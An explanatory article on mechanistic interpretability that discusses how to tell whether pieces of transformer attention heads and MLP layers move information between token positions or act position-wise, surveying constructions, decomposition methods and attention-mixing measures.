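# Classifying transformer subcomponents as attention-like or MLP-like

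## What attention heads, MLP layers and subcomponents are

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models, including the ones in ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and, at each place in the sequence, predicts the next token. Most of its computation happens in attention heads, which bring information from one place in the text to another, and MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron), which process the information at each place separately.

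Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, have started to split heads and MLP layers into much smaller pieces. A piece of a head may not do what heads usually do. Classifying it as attention-like or MLP-like means finding out whether it does the usual work of a head or of an MLP layer.

### One head and one MLP layer, written out

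A token position is a token's place in the input. For each position $i$, the network keeps a vector $x_i$ of $d$ numbers, which starts as an encoding of the token. Every head and every MLP layer reads this vector and adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no computing itself but lets layers pass information to one another.

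In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a small four-layer language model so that they could decompose it. Its vectors have 768 entries, and each layer has six heads and 3,072 MLP neurons.

An attention head first turns each vector into three shorter ones, using three matrices whose entries come from training:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

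These are the query, the key and the value, each with $d_h$ entries (128 in the small model). The head then scores pairs of positions by the inner product of query and key:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

The sum runs over position $i$ and the positions before it, since a model that predicts the next token cannot draw on later ones. Scores of 2, 0 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. When $A_{ij}$ is large, people say that position $i$ "attends" to position $j$. Last, the head takes the weighted sum of the values, and a fourth matrix projects it back to $d$ entries:

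$$\text{head}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$$

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the four matrices work as two pairs, which one can study separately. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$, the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to.

An MLP layer is simpler:

$$\text{mlp}_i = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x_i + b_1) + b_2$$

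The matrix $W_1$ has one row per neuron, and each neuron's input is the inner product of its row with $x_i$, plus a constant from the vector $b_1$. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron's input separately to give the neuron's value. The original transformer used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix $W_2$ has one column per neuron. The layer scales each column by its neuron's value, sums the columns, and adds a second constant vector $b_2$.

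Both formulas leave out a normalisation step, which rescales each position's vector before a layer uses it. The important difference is that the MLP formula uses only $x_i$, the vector at position $i$, while the head formula uses $x_j$ for every $j$ up to $i$.

### The usual division of labour

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version of the standard view, that attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while MLP layers often transform features and retrieve facts. A feature is a pattern in the vector that stands for some concept. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which a head brings features for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into the vector at one position, and an MLP layer at that position combines them, which strengthens a feature for the Golden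 Gate Bridge.

*RadixMLP* (2026), an engineering paper on avoiding repeated work when transformers run, makes the same distinction, describing attention as "sequence-mixing" and MLP layers as "position-wise". If two prompts open with the same tokens, their vectors at those positions are identical, so the MLP layers need to process them only once.

Although an MLP layer is position-wise, its input $x_i$ already contains whatever earlier heads wrote there, so changing the words "Golden Gate" may well change the layer's output at "Bridge". The layer itself can't fetch information that isn't already at its position. A sensible definition therefore has to depend only on what a subcomponent does with the vectors it receives, not on how those vectors were produced.

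The survey's hedges ("mostly", "often") are justified. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of heads that attend mainly to the present token and whose OV circuit has large negative eigenvalues, meaning that the head writes back roughly the negative of what it reads. Such a head may delete information from the residual stream, and it moves almost nothing between positions. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) describes two further findings about whole blocks. Liang and colleagues found that blocks in time series transformers often degenerate into MLPs, with the MLP layer doing nearly all the useful work. An experiment with MixiT, a transformer whose attention scores are random, suggested that attention largely drives reasoning from the context, while attention and MLPs store knowledge together. The first finding concerns numerical series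 and may not carry over to language. None of this is surprising, since in theory one can even build a head that imitates a neuron.

### Why researchers cut finer than heads and layers

Heads and layers are units of design, and nothing in training forces each one to hold a single job.

One head in the small model puts about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token, according to the web version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026). That would make it a standard "previous token head", but it also attends to recent punctuation, brackets and line breaks. When the current token is itself one of these, the head seems to put extra weight on the current position. A single label for the whole head would cover both a part that moves information between positions and a part that sometimes doesn't.

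Other models also have heads with several functions. Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", also complete acronyms and copy earlier words, according to earlier work reviewed in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The standard way to learn what a part does is to ablate it, meaning remove it and see what breaks. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) explains that removing a head with several functions disrupts all of them at once, so the experimenter learns that the head matters but not what for.

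One job can also be spread over several heads. He et al. use "attention superposition" for both this and a single head doing several jobs. They trained a replacement for the attention layers of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using thousands of very narrow heads. They then measured how many original heads were needed to account for 90 percent of each narrow head's output. About half needed only one original head, about a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. These figures come from the paper's appendix, and they conflict with its main text, which gives the share spread over several heads as about 25 percent rather than half. The narrow heads are also learned approximations, so the figures partly reflect the replacement rather than Pythia itself.

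Braun and colleagues have more direct evidence, from the original weights. They picked one small piece of the query matrix and one of the key matrix in a single attention layer, and removed the interaction between them from the attention scores. Attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head that had a fair amount of it. So this pair of pieces, acting across heads, produces the "previous token" behavior in that layer.

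### Subcomponents, causal importance and clusters

Those pieces are subcomponents. A subcomponent is a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix, which means that two vectors describe it completely: one for the direction it reads and one for the direction it writes. Bushnaq and colleagues approximate each matrix of the model as a sum of such pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c r_c^\top$$

where $r_c$ is the read direction and $u_c$ the write direction of piece $c$. Given an input vector $z$, the piece computes the inner product $r_c \cdot z$ and outputs $u_c$ scaled by that number. It can never output anything except multiples of $u_c$. There may be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so that a matrix can hold more mechanisms than it has dimensions.

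An optimisation procedure finds the subcomponents by checking which ones the model doesn't need on each input. In the small model, it could use up to 38,912 subcomponents across 24 matrices and ended up using about 10,000. The model needs an average of 205 of them to produce its output at each position.

Every matrix in a head multiplies one position's vector at a time, so a subcomponent of an attention matrix does the same. For example, the output of a value subcomponent at position 5 depends only on $x_5$. Information crosses between positions only in the weighted sum. Every subcomponent in the network is therefore position-wise on its own, and it can be attention-like only through what the rest of the head does with its output.

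Causal importance is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates, for each subcomponent, input and token position, how far one can remove the subcomponent there without changing the model's output. At 0, one can remove all or part of it, along with any selection of other unimportant subcomponents, while at 1 one can't remove any of it. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) sets out this definition and tests it on toy models. A second neural network predicts the number, and its prediction can be wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues searched the four-layer model for the most damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents, and after 320 steps they had found some whose removal wrecked the output.

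A subcomponent can respond strongly without being causally important. The query subcomponent L1.Attn.q:308 responds strongly to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs. Its response depends only on the verb, but Braun and colleagues found that it is causally important mainly when a word like "it", "there" or "here" came before, as in "there is", and usually not after "she" or "they". Their explanation is that a query affects the output only by changing where a head attends, which requires a matching key earlier in the text.

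A cluster is a group of subcomponents, possibly from several matrices and layers, that researchers think carry out one computation together. In their toy models, where they knew the right answer, Bushnaq and colleagues could group the subcomponents by eye. For the language model, they wrote an algorithm that groups subcomponents that tend to be causally important on the same inputs and at the same positions. One cluster contains a subcomponent from the value matrix of layer 1 and two from the value matrix of layer 2, all of which respond mostly to opening angle brackets. The method is still rough. It compares importances only at the same position, so it may never group the query and key subcomponents of one mechanism. The researchers rarely used clusters in their analysis because individual subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret.

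### Two questions behind one label

A name like L1.Attn.q:308 gives a subcomponent's location label, which in this case is the query matrix of the attention layer in layer 1 (counting from 0). The location label comes from the architecture and is the same for every input. A functional label describes whether the subcomponent's effect at a position depends on information from other positions, and assigning one requires evidence about what the model does.

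The two often agree. Given "The princess lost", the small model predicts "her" with probability 0.586, and Braun and colleagues traced one route to that prediction. At "princess", two subcomponents of the first MLP layer respond to the word, one of which is active on female names and words about women, among other things. A value subcomponent in the last attention layer reads the result, attention carries it one position forward, and an output subcomponent at "lost" raises the probability of "her". Without this output subcomponent, the model's top prediction is "his". The two MLP subcomponents use only information at "princess", and the attention subcomponents let that word affect the prediction at "lost".

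In another of their examples, the model has to close the bracket in "< u , v >". One of the subcomponents it needs is L3.Attn.v:120, a value subcomponent of the last attention layer, at the position of "v", where the model makes its prediction. Braun and colleagues read this as self-attention, with the layer attending from "v" to "v". Although the subcomponent is in an attention layer, on this prompt it passes along information that was already at "v", which is the kind of job an MLP layer does. The match isn't exact, because softmax makes the weight on "v" depend on the scores of the other positions too. On another prompt, the same subcomponent might well carry information forward from an earlier position.

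From here on, a subcomponent is "attention-like" if its effect depends on information taken from other positions, and "MLP-like" if its effect depends only on information already at the same position, including anything that earlier heads brought there. These labels apply whichever matrix the subcomponent comes from. As the bracket example suggests, the label is a matter of degree and can change with the input, so a score would suit it better than a yes or no. Researchers have not agreed on a score, and there seems to be no paper mainly about one. Many of the existing measures were designed for other purposes, such as describing heads or tracing circuits.

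## How far heads and MLP neurons can stand in for each other

An attention head can compute the same function as an MLP neuron, exactly for some activation functions and approximately for others, but a neuron can't replicate a head that uses information from another token position. These results describe what heads and neurons can compute in principle, and trained models may use only part of that range.

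### A head that computes a neuron

Write $a$ for a neuron's input. One common choice for the nonlinear function $\sigma$, also called the activation function, is SiLU:

$$\text{SiLU}(a) = a \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

The fraction is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1 as $a$ grows. SiLU therefore leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero.

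Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, proved that a single head can compute this function. Their proof uses the fact that a softmax over two scores, $a$ and 0, is also a sigmoid:

$$\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+e^{0}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

Their head can attend only to its own position, which has score $a$ and value $a$, and to a "bias token", an extra position that holds the same constant vector whatever the text. The bias token has score 0 and value 0. The weighted sum of the two values is $a$ times the sigmoid of $a$, which is the SiLU function.

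If $a = 2$, for example, the weights are 0.881 on the head's own position and 0.119 on the bias token. The output is $0.881 \times 2 + 0.119 \times 0 = 1.762$, which is SiLU(2). If $a = -2$, the weights swap and the output is about $-0.238$, which is SiLU(−2). (Huben and Morris use scores of 0 and $-a$. The weights come out the same, because softmax depends only on the difference between scores.)

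The head has an internal dimension of 1, so its query, key and value are single numbers. The query and value are both $a$, up to scaling. All the heads that replace a layer can share one set of key weights, so each head, like a neuron, needs only two vectors of its own, one to read $a$ and one to write the output.

Each of the head's four matrices is rank one, so the head amounts to a cluster of four subcomponents. All four are labeled as attention by their location, but together they compute a purely MLP-like function.

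### Limits of the construction

The proof covers SiLU and scaled versions of it, which can closely approximate two other common activation functions, ReLU and GeLU. The function $\text{SiLU}(ka)/k$ is close to ReLU when $k$ is large, with an error of at most $0.2785/k$, or under 0.003 for $k = 100$. With $k = 1.702$, the same function approximates GeLU with a maximum error of about 0.02. Increasing $k$ doesn't reduce that error, so small errors could add up over the layers of a GeLU network.

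Many current models use a gated activation function called SwiGLU, in which each neuron multiplies the SiLU of one linear function of its input vector by a second linear function of the same vector. The construction as it stands doesn't cover these neurons, because a head's output at its own position is a softmax weight times one linear function of the vector, whereas a SwiGLU neuron's output is a sigmoid times the product of two.

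The conversion also requires one attention head per neuron. Each layer of GPT-3 has 96 heads, and Huben and Morris calculated that it would need 49,152 more. By their count, GPT-3's MLP layers have twice as many parameters as its attention layers but would be equivalent to about 500 times as many heads.

The construction also changes the mask, the rule for which positions a head may attend to. A head in a normal language model may attend to any earlier position, but this construction forbids all of them except the bias token. Huben and Morris showed that a head can approximate any mask through its query and key weights alone, if the residual stream has an extra entry for every position and some of the weights are very large. They say a size of about 1.6 billion is sufficient for GPT-2, although the bounds they list give a figure eight times larger. They acknowledge that weights of that size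 would interfere with normal training methods. It seems very unlikely that a trained model contains a head of exactly this kind, though it could contain heads that approximate one on some inputs.

### Models without MLP layers

*Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) goes further, proving that two layers of attention, with linear maps but no MLP layers, can approximate any continuous function from one sequence of vectors to another, as long as the inputs stay within a bounded region. In its construction, a head approximates a ReLU that levels off at both ends. The construction divides the output range into $p$ steps, stores each step's value as something the head can attend to, and uses softmax to select the nearest one. For outputs between 0 and 1 and $p = 100$, the rounding error is at most 0.01, and there is a small additional error because softmax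 never puts all its weight on one value. The head attends to the stored values as it does to the bias token, and neither contains information from the text. *Is In-Context Universality Enough?* (2025) has a more modest construction in which heads do only the matrix multiplications of an MLP and the activation function remains a separate step.

In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) removed the MLP layers from a transformer and gave each head "persistent vectors", which are keys and values learned in training that stay the same for every input. On enwik8, a benchmark of Wikipedia text, their model with 114 million parameters matched a standard transformer with 209 million. Without the persistent vectors, it did poorly. It also did worse when half the heads attended only to the text and the other half only to the persistent vectors, though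 that variant had fewer usable parameters. So the heads that worked best mixed the two jobs, and labeling each one as either attention-like or MLP-like would have described them badly.

Simply deleting the MLP layers harms performance more. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues, 2026) compared attention-only models with standard ones of up to 87 million parameters. The standard models' loss was lower by 0.47 nats at equal depth and by 0.26 nats at equal training compute. At equal depth, this means the standard model gave the correct next token about 1.6 times as much probability, on a geometric average. Attention-only models did better when the answer was in the prompt and worse when it had to come from training. In these models, the matrix that writes the heads' output took over some of the build-up of content that normally occurs in MLP layers,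 so the usual division of labour depends partly on which components are available.

*Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (2025) reports the milder result that MLP layers sped up training but didn't improve performance on new datasets. Ndubuaku and colleagues matched their models in three ways and tuned the learning rate for each, so their result probably deserves more weight.

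### What an MLP layer can't do

The prompts "red car" and "blue car" have the same vector at "car" before the first layer, because the token and its position are the same. An MLP layer computes its output at "car" from that vector alone, so its output is also the same in both. Adding neurons or MLP layers, or changing the activation function, wouldn't change this. A head can attend from "car" to the previous token and write a different vector in each case.

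An MLP layer here lacks only access to the other position, as a small experiment in *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) illustrates. The task was to multiply two numbers, each given as a token. With attention removed and the vectors for the two numbers concatenated as its input, an MLP performed as well as the transformer and learned the general rule faster.

One can still write a head as an MLP if the weights may change with the text. Lu and Yang (2026), in *HyperMLP*, do this by rearranging the usual formula. In the notation used here, with the vectors up to position $i$ as the columns of a matrix $X$, the head becomes

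$$\text{head}_i = W_2(X)\,\phi\big(W_1(X)\,x_i\big)$$

with

$$W_1(X) = \frac{X^\top W_K^\top W_Q}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad W_2(X) = W_O W_V X$$

where $\phi$ is softmax. This is a two-layer MLP with one hidden neuron for each position so far, and the text supplies its weights. An ordinary MLP layer has the same weights for every text. Lu and Yang haven't removed the dependence on other positions, only moved it into the weights.

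The only ability that separates attention layers from MLP layers is access to other positions, so the labels are based on it. Most of the difficulty in scoring comes from the subcomponents of attention layers, which may contribute to either attention-like or MLP-like effects.

The criterion has to be based on the information a head gets from other positions, not the attention weight it puts on them. In the example with $a = 2$, the head puts 12 percent of its weight on another position but gets no information about the text from it. Trained heads often do something similar when they put most of their attention on the first token. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) hypothesizes that this may be a way of turning the head off.

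### MLP layers as key-value memories

Conversely, the MLP formula looks a lot like attention. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) described each neuron as a key-value pair, with its row of $W_1$ as the key and its column of $W_2$ as the value. The layer's output is a sum of the values, weighted by how well the input matches each key. The layer differs from an older kind of memory network only in applying a function such as ReLU to the matches instead of softmax.

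"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" investigated what MLP keys match by sampling 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer language model and collecting the 25 pieces of text that triggered each one most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every sampled key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers they were more often about meaning, such as text about TV shows.

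A neuron that responds to a pattern like "about TV shows" can depend on words throughout the prompt, and earlier heads must have brought information about those words to the neuron's position. If a score didn't correct for this, many ordinary neurons would look attention-like, so the score should hold the neuron's input fixed or account for the earlier heads' contribution separately.

The evidence on values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a prediction of the next token and compared it with the token that followed the key's strongest trigger text. Agreement was near zero in the first ten layers and rose to only about 3.5 percent in the upper ones, though agreement by chance would be 0.0004 percent.

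The key-value description has held up for newer models. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compares raw neurons in five models, some with SwiGLU, against sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a layer's activity into readable features. On a test of how well simple classifiers could detect known concepts, the autoencoder scored 0.846 and the raw neurons 0.827 in the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. But a transformer with random weights scored 0.798, so the test doesn't sharply separate good descriptions from bad ones.

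Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, treat attention and MLP layers as memories that differ mainly in how long their contents last. A head's keys and values come from the current text and the model discards them afterwards, while an MLP layer's come from training and persist. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) proposes a similar division, in which heads pass on information identifying the current sequence and MLP layers use it to retrieve what they have memorised.

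### Unpack

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, used the shared form to develop Unpack, a method for tracing a model's computation. They write the output of both attention and MLP layers as $\phi(S)\,U$, where $S$ is a set of scores, $\phi$ turns the scores into weights, and $U$ is the content to be weighted.

| | Attention head at position $i$ | MLP layer at position $i$ |
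|---|---|---|
| Scores $S$ | $q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}$, one for each position $j$ | $W_1 x_i$, one for each neuron |
| Function $\phi$ | softmax | ReLU, GeLU or similar |
| Content $U$ | values $v_j$, computed from the text | columns of $W_2$, fixed after training |

The attention scores are bilinear, meaning that each depends on $x_i$ through the query and $x_j$ through the key, and is linear in either vector when the other is fixed. The MLP scores depend only on $x_i$ and are linear in it.

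Because the residual stream is a sum, one can split either kind of score by where its input came from. If $c_{m,j}$ is what component $m$ (an earlier head or MLP layer, or the initial encoding of the token) wrote at position $j$, then

$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \frac{q_i \cdot (W_K c_{m,j})}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

and each term gives one component's share of the attention score. A similar sum works for the input of a neuron. Both need an approximation for the normalisation step, which Unpack treats as a fixed rescaling.

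Unpack works backward from the model's prediction. It first measures how much each component's output raised the score of the predicted token. It then divides that credit among the items the component selected from, according to how much each contributed. For a head the items are positions, and for an MLP layer they are neurons. Next it divides each item's share among the earlier components that caused its selection. It repeats these steps until all the credit reaches the input tokens. For example, if a head adds 4 units to the score of "Alice", 3 of them through an earlier "Alice", those 3 units move to that earlier position, and Unpack continues from there. Credit that passes through an MLP layer stays at the same position.

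Chen and colleagues tested Unpack on prompts like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Alice". Other researchers had already worked out by hand which heads in GPT-2 small do this. The best of six versions of Unpack, which follows credit through the query, key and value, gave the most credit to the correct name on 97 of 100 prompts. Versions that follow only the key scored between 1 and 21 percent. Chen and colleagues picked the best version using these same prompts, so 97 percent is probably somewhat too high. But that version also ranked the correct name first on every prompt for all four larger Pythia models, which have from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

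A method could do well here just by detecting that the model copies a name from the prompt. To check this, the researchers traced the score for the wrong answer, "Bob". The second "Bob", which marks the name as a repeat, received 7.3 percent of the positive credit, against 23.9 percent for a name in the same place that appeared only once. The first "Bob" received 22.2 percent. The low credit for the second "Bob" fits the earlier finding that GPT-2 small detects the repeated name and suppresses it. Unpack also recovered the three known connections between groups of heads in at least 95 percent of its traces, when the researchers looked at the right input (query, key or value) for each connection. Ranking by total credit across all inputs works less well, because MLP layers and early heads accumulate credit from very many weak paths.

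They also removed components' contributions from the inputs of later layers and measured how much the predictions got worse. Unpack's scores ranked components well by how much damage their removal caused, with average rank correlations within a layer of 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLP layers. This supports the scores for single steps more than the long backward traces. Those traces were tested on only one task, and each describes a single run of the model without changing anything in it.

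One could adapt Unpack, which Chen and colleagues designed for another purpose, to label components. At each attention step, one could add up the credit that moves to other positions and compare it with the credit that stays. This would give a rough score for a head on a given prompt, but it would count credit sent to an uninformative first token as if the head had brought in information.

### Why the formulas can't supply the label

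None of the differences in the table works as a test for whether a component is attention-like or MLP-like. Softmax, for example, isn't a reliable mark of attention. Sukhbaatar and colleagues replaced the ReLU in MLP layers with softmax, and Lu and Yang built attention-style layers with ReLU that beat softmax attention in their tests.

The bilinear score doesn't always distinguish heads from neurons, though it looks more promising because it involves two positions. If a head attends to its own position, both vectors in the score are $x_i$, so the score depends only on that position. If a head attends to a bias token, the key is constant and the score is linear in $x_i$, as in a neuron. The value a head reads from its own position also depends only on $x_i$, so the content $U$ doesn't always distinguish heads from neurons either.

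In the bracket-closing example, L3.Attn.v:120 has the same place in the same equation whether the layer attends from "v" to "v" or from "v" to an earlier token. Its function depends on the attention weights for that prompt and the information the values carry, both of which have to be measured in the trained model.

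## Scores read from attention patterns and token mixing

Where each head attends is the easiest thing to measure in a running model. For a text of $n$ tokens, a head's attention weights $A_{ij}$ form an $n \times n$ grid called its attention pattern. Row $i$ holds the weights that position $i$ gives to itself and to earlier positions, so the diagonal holds the weight each position gives itself.

### Attention to the current token

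Researchers often turn an attention pattern into a score by averaging some of its entries. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), for example, a head's previous-token score is the average weight from each token to the one before it. Averaging the diagonal instead gives the current-token attention share:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_{ii}$$

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, used this average to find "Identity Heads", whose patterns are nearly diagonal. In GPT-2 small, L0H3 (head 3 of layer 0) scored highest, and several other early heads and L4H7 also scored high. They wanted to explain why L4H7 reads and writes in directions that overlap with those of so many other heads. Using the score to label heads as MLP-like would adapt it to a different purpose.

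A head with a share near 1 works locally, because the other terms in its weighted sum almost vanish. When $A_{ii} = 1$,

$$\text{head}_i = W_O W_V x_i$$

which depends only on the vector at position $i$. But this is a linear map, so the head can't switch on and off with its input as a neuron does. The head that computes SiLU can, but only by moving its weight to the bias token when its input is negative, so the share would make it look attention-like on such inputs.

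The purpose of Identity Heads is also unclear. The residual stream already carries each position's vector forward, and Yamagiwa and colleagues say that separating L4H7's contribution from the residual stream's needs more work. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes a similar head, in a small two-layer model, that attends almost entirely to the current token. The head seems to help predict some common word sequences, but the researchers don't yet fully understand its role.

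There is no standard cutoff for a high share. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) assigns a pattern to a head if the pattern receives more than a set fraction of the head's attention, such as 40 percent. The current-token share also depends on the length of the text, because early tokens have few positions to attend to and the first token can attend only to itself. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all available positions would have a share of 0.29 on a text of 10 tokens and 0.05 on a text of 100. It therefore makes sense to compare heads on texts of equal length and to leave out the first position.

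### Weighting attention by the values

A large weight on a tiny value vector moves very little information. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and 0.1 to the current one, and the two value vectors have norms (lengths) of 0.05 and 1.0. By raw weights, the cross-position share is 0.90. Multiplying each weight by the norm of its value gives a different answer:

$$\frac{\sum_{j \neq i} A_{ij}\,\lVert v_j\rVert}{\sum_{j} A_{ij}\,\lVert v_j\rVert} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 1.0} = \frac{0.045}{0.145} \approx 0.31$$

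Most of what this head writes comes from the current token, even though most of its raw attention weight is on other tokens. Using the norm of $W_O v_j$ is slightly better, since the output matrix stretches some values more than others.

The numbers in this example are made up, but real heads do something similar. Goro Kobayashi and colleagues introduced this kind of norm-based analysis in 2020. They found that BERT, a language model that reads a whole text at once and fills in missing words, tends to put large attention weights on frequent tokens with small value vectors. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) describes this as wasting attention.

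Even 0.31 could be too high. If every text starts with the same marker token, the first position works like the bias token, and the cross-position share should be 0. One could correct for this by averaging the value vectors at each position over many texts and subtracting that average from each value vector before taking the norm.

### Heads that write almost nothing

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that attracts a lot of attention without meaning much. If its value vector is close to zero, a head that attends mostly to it writes almost nothing and is effectively off.

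Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 scores for finding inactive heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. The scores included the average weight on the first token, the average norm of the values and the average norm of the head's output. For each score, they zeroed the outputs of the heads it marked as inactive, selected separately for each input, and tested the models on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions.

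When they selected heads by the weight on the first token, they could zero only 4.6 percent of heads on average while keeping accuracy within 1 percent of the original. With the best of the other eleven scores for each model, they could zero 12.2 percent. That figure is probably a little too high, since they picked the best score on the same benchmark. Still, for 8 of the 14 models, the best score was the norm of a head's output divided by the average for its layer.

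The weight on the first token was also unstable across benchmarks. To mark 15 percent of heads as inactive in one OLMo model, the researchers needed a cutoff of 0.077 on MMLU but 0.265 on PIQA. The marked heads were mainly in later layers on MMLU, while many were in early layers on PIQA. With the output norm, the cutoffs were 0.457 on MMLU and 0.435 on PIQA, and the layers of the marked heads hardly changed.

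These results matter for labelling because raw weights give opposite scores to two kinds of head that don't move information. A head that attends only to a sink has a cross-position share of 1, and a head that attends only to its own position has a share of 0. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* covers both with its definition of a "soft attention switch", a head that at some positions outputs either zero or the position's own vector. A head that outputs zero shouldn't get either label, so checking the size of a head's output before scoring it would be sensible.

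### What a block mixes in and what it keeps

Because a head adds its output to an existing vector, researchers compared what a layer brings in from other positions with what it keeps. Most of this work dates from 2020 to 2024, and its main purpose was to explain how context shapes a model's vectors and predictions, not to sort components into types.

Kobayashi and colleagues studied the "attention block", which consists of all the heads in a layer, the addition to the residual stream and the normalisation step. They split its output at position $i$ into a part $m_i$ from other positions and a part $k_i$ from position $i$ itself:

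$$m_i = \sum_{j \neq i}\sum_h A^h_{ij}\, W_O^h W_V^h x_j, \qquad k_i = x_i + \sum_h A^h_{ii}\, W_O^h W_V^h x_i$$

Here $h$ runs over the heads, and the formulas leave out constant terms. The mixing ratio is

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert g(m_i)\rVert}{\lVert g(m_i)\rVert + \lVert g(k_i)\rVert}$$

where $g$ is the rescaling that normalisation applies. The split is exact, because normalisation divides both parts by the same number.

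They compared this ratio with simpler ones on Wikipedia text, using BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, a model of the same kind. The averages depend heavily on what the measure includes:

| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and values | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights, with the residual stream assumed to count for half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
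| Weights, values and the residual stream | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| All of these and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The last figure is low partly because the heads' outputs are small compared with the vectors they are added to. The value and output matrices tend to shrink vectors, and the largest attention weights often go to small vectors. The ratio for individual tokens in BERT-base ranged from 1.3 to 61.3 percent. In the middle and later layers, it was higher for masked words (19 to 30 percent) than overall (15 to 20 percent), which makes sense because the model has to guess masked words from context.

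The second row of the table is more useful than the last for labelling a head. The large drop between them comes from the residual stream, which contains what the position already held and not what the heads wrote. The full mixing ratio would make nearly every attention layer look MLP-like, including layers whose heads take most of their output from other positions.

### ALTI

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, argued that norms are a poor measure of contribution because they ignore direction. They also pointed out that a few entries in these models' vectors are very large and dominate the usual Euclidean norm. Their method, ALTI, instead measures how close each position's part is to the whole output. If $y_i$ is the block's output and $t_{ij}$ is the part that came from position $j$, then

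$$d_{ij} = \lVert y_i - t_{ij}\rVert_1, \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - d_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - d_{ik})}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries.

For example, suppose one position contributes $(4, 3)$ and another contributes $(0, -3)$, so the output is $(4, 0)$. The Euclidean norms of the contributions are 5 and 3, which would give the second position 3/8 of the credit. ALTI uses the L1 norm, under which the output has size 4 and the contributions are at distances 3 and 7 from it, so the first position gets all the credit. This seems too harsh, because the second position did cancel part of what the first one wrote. ALTI could therefore miss a head that deletes information.

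Ferrando and colleagues trace information through the whole model by multiplying the contribution tables of successive layers, so small amounts of mixing compound quickly. If every block credited 80 percent of a position's output to the input at that same position, the route that stays there through 12 layers would carry only about 7 percent of the credit ($0.8^{12}$).

"Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer" tests ALTI by deleting the words it ranks as most important and measuring how much the model's confidence falls. On short film reviews with BERT, the average fall was 0.317, compared with 0.223 for the best gradient-based method and 0.074 for rollout, an older method that multiplies attention weights. This is good evidence that ALTI finds the words that matter to a prediction. But the test covers the whole model, so it can't confirm that ALTI's scores are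 right for a single layer or head.

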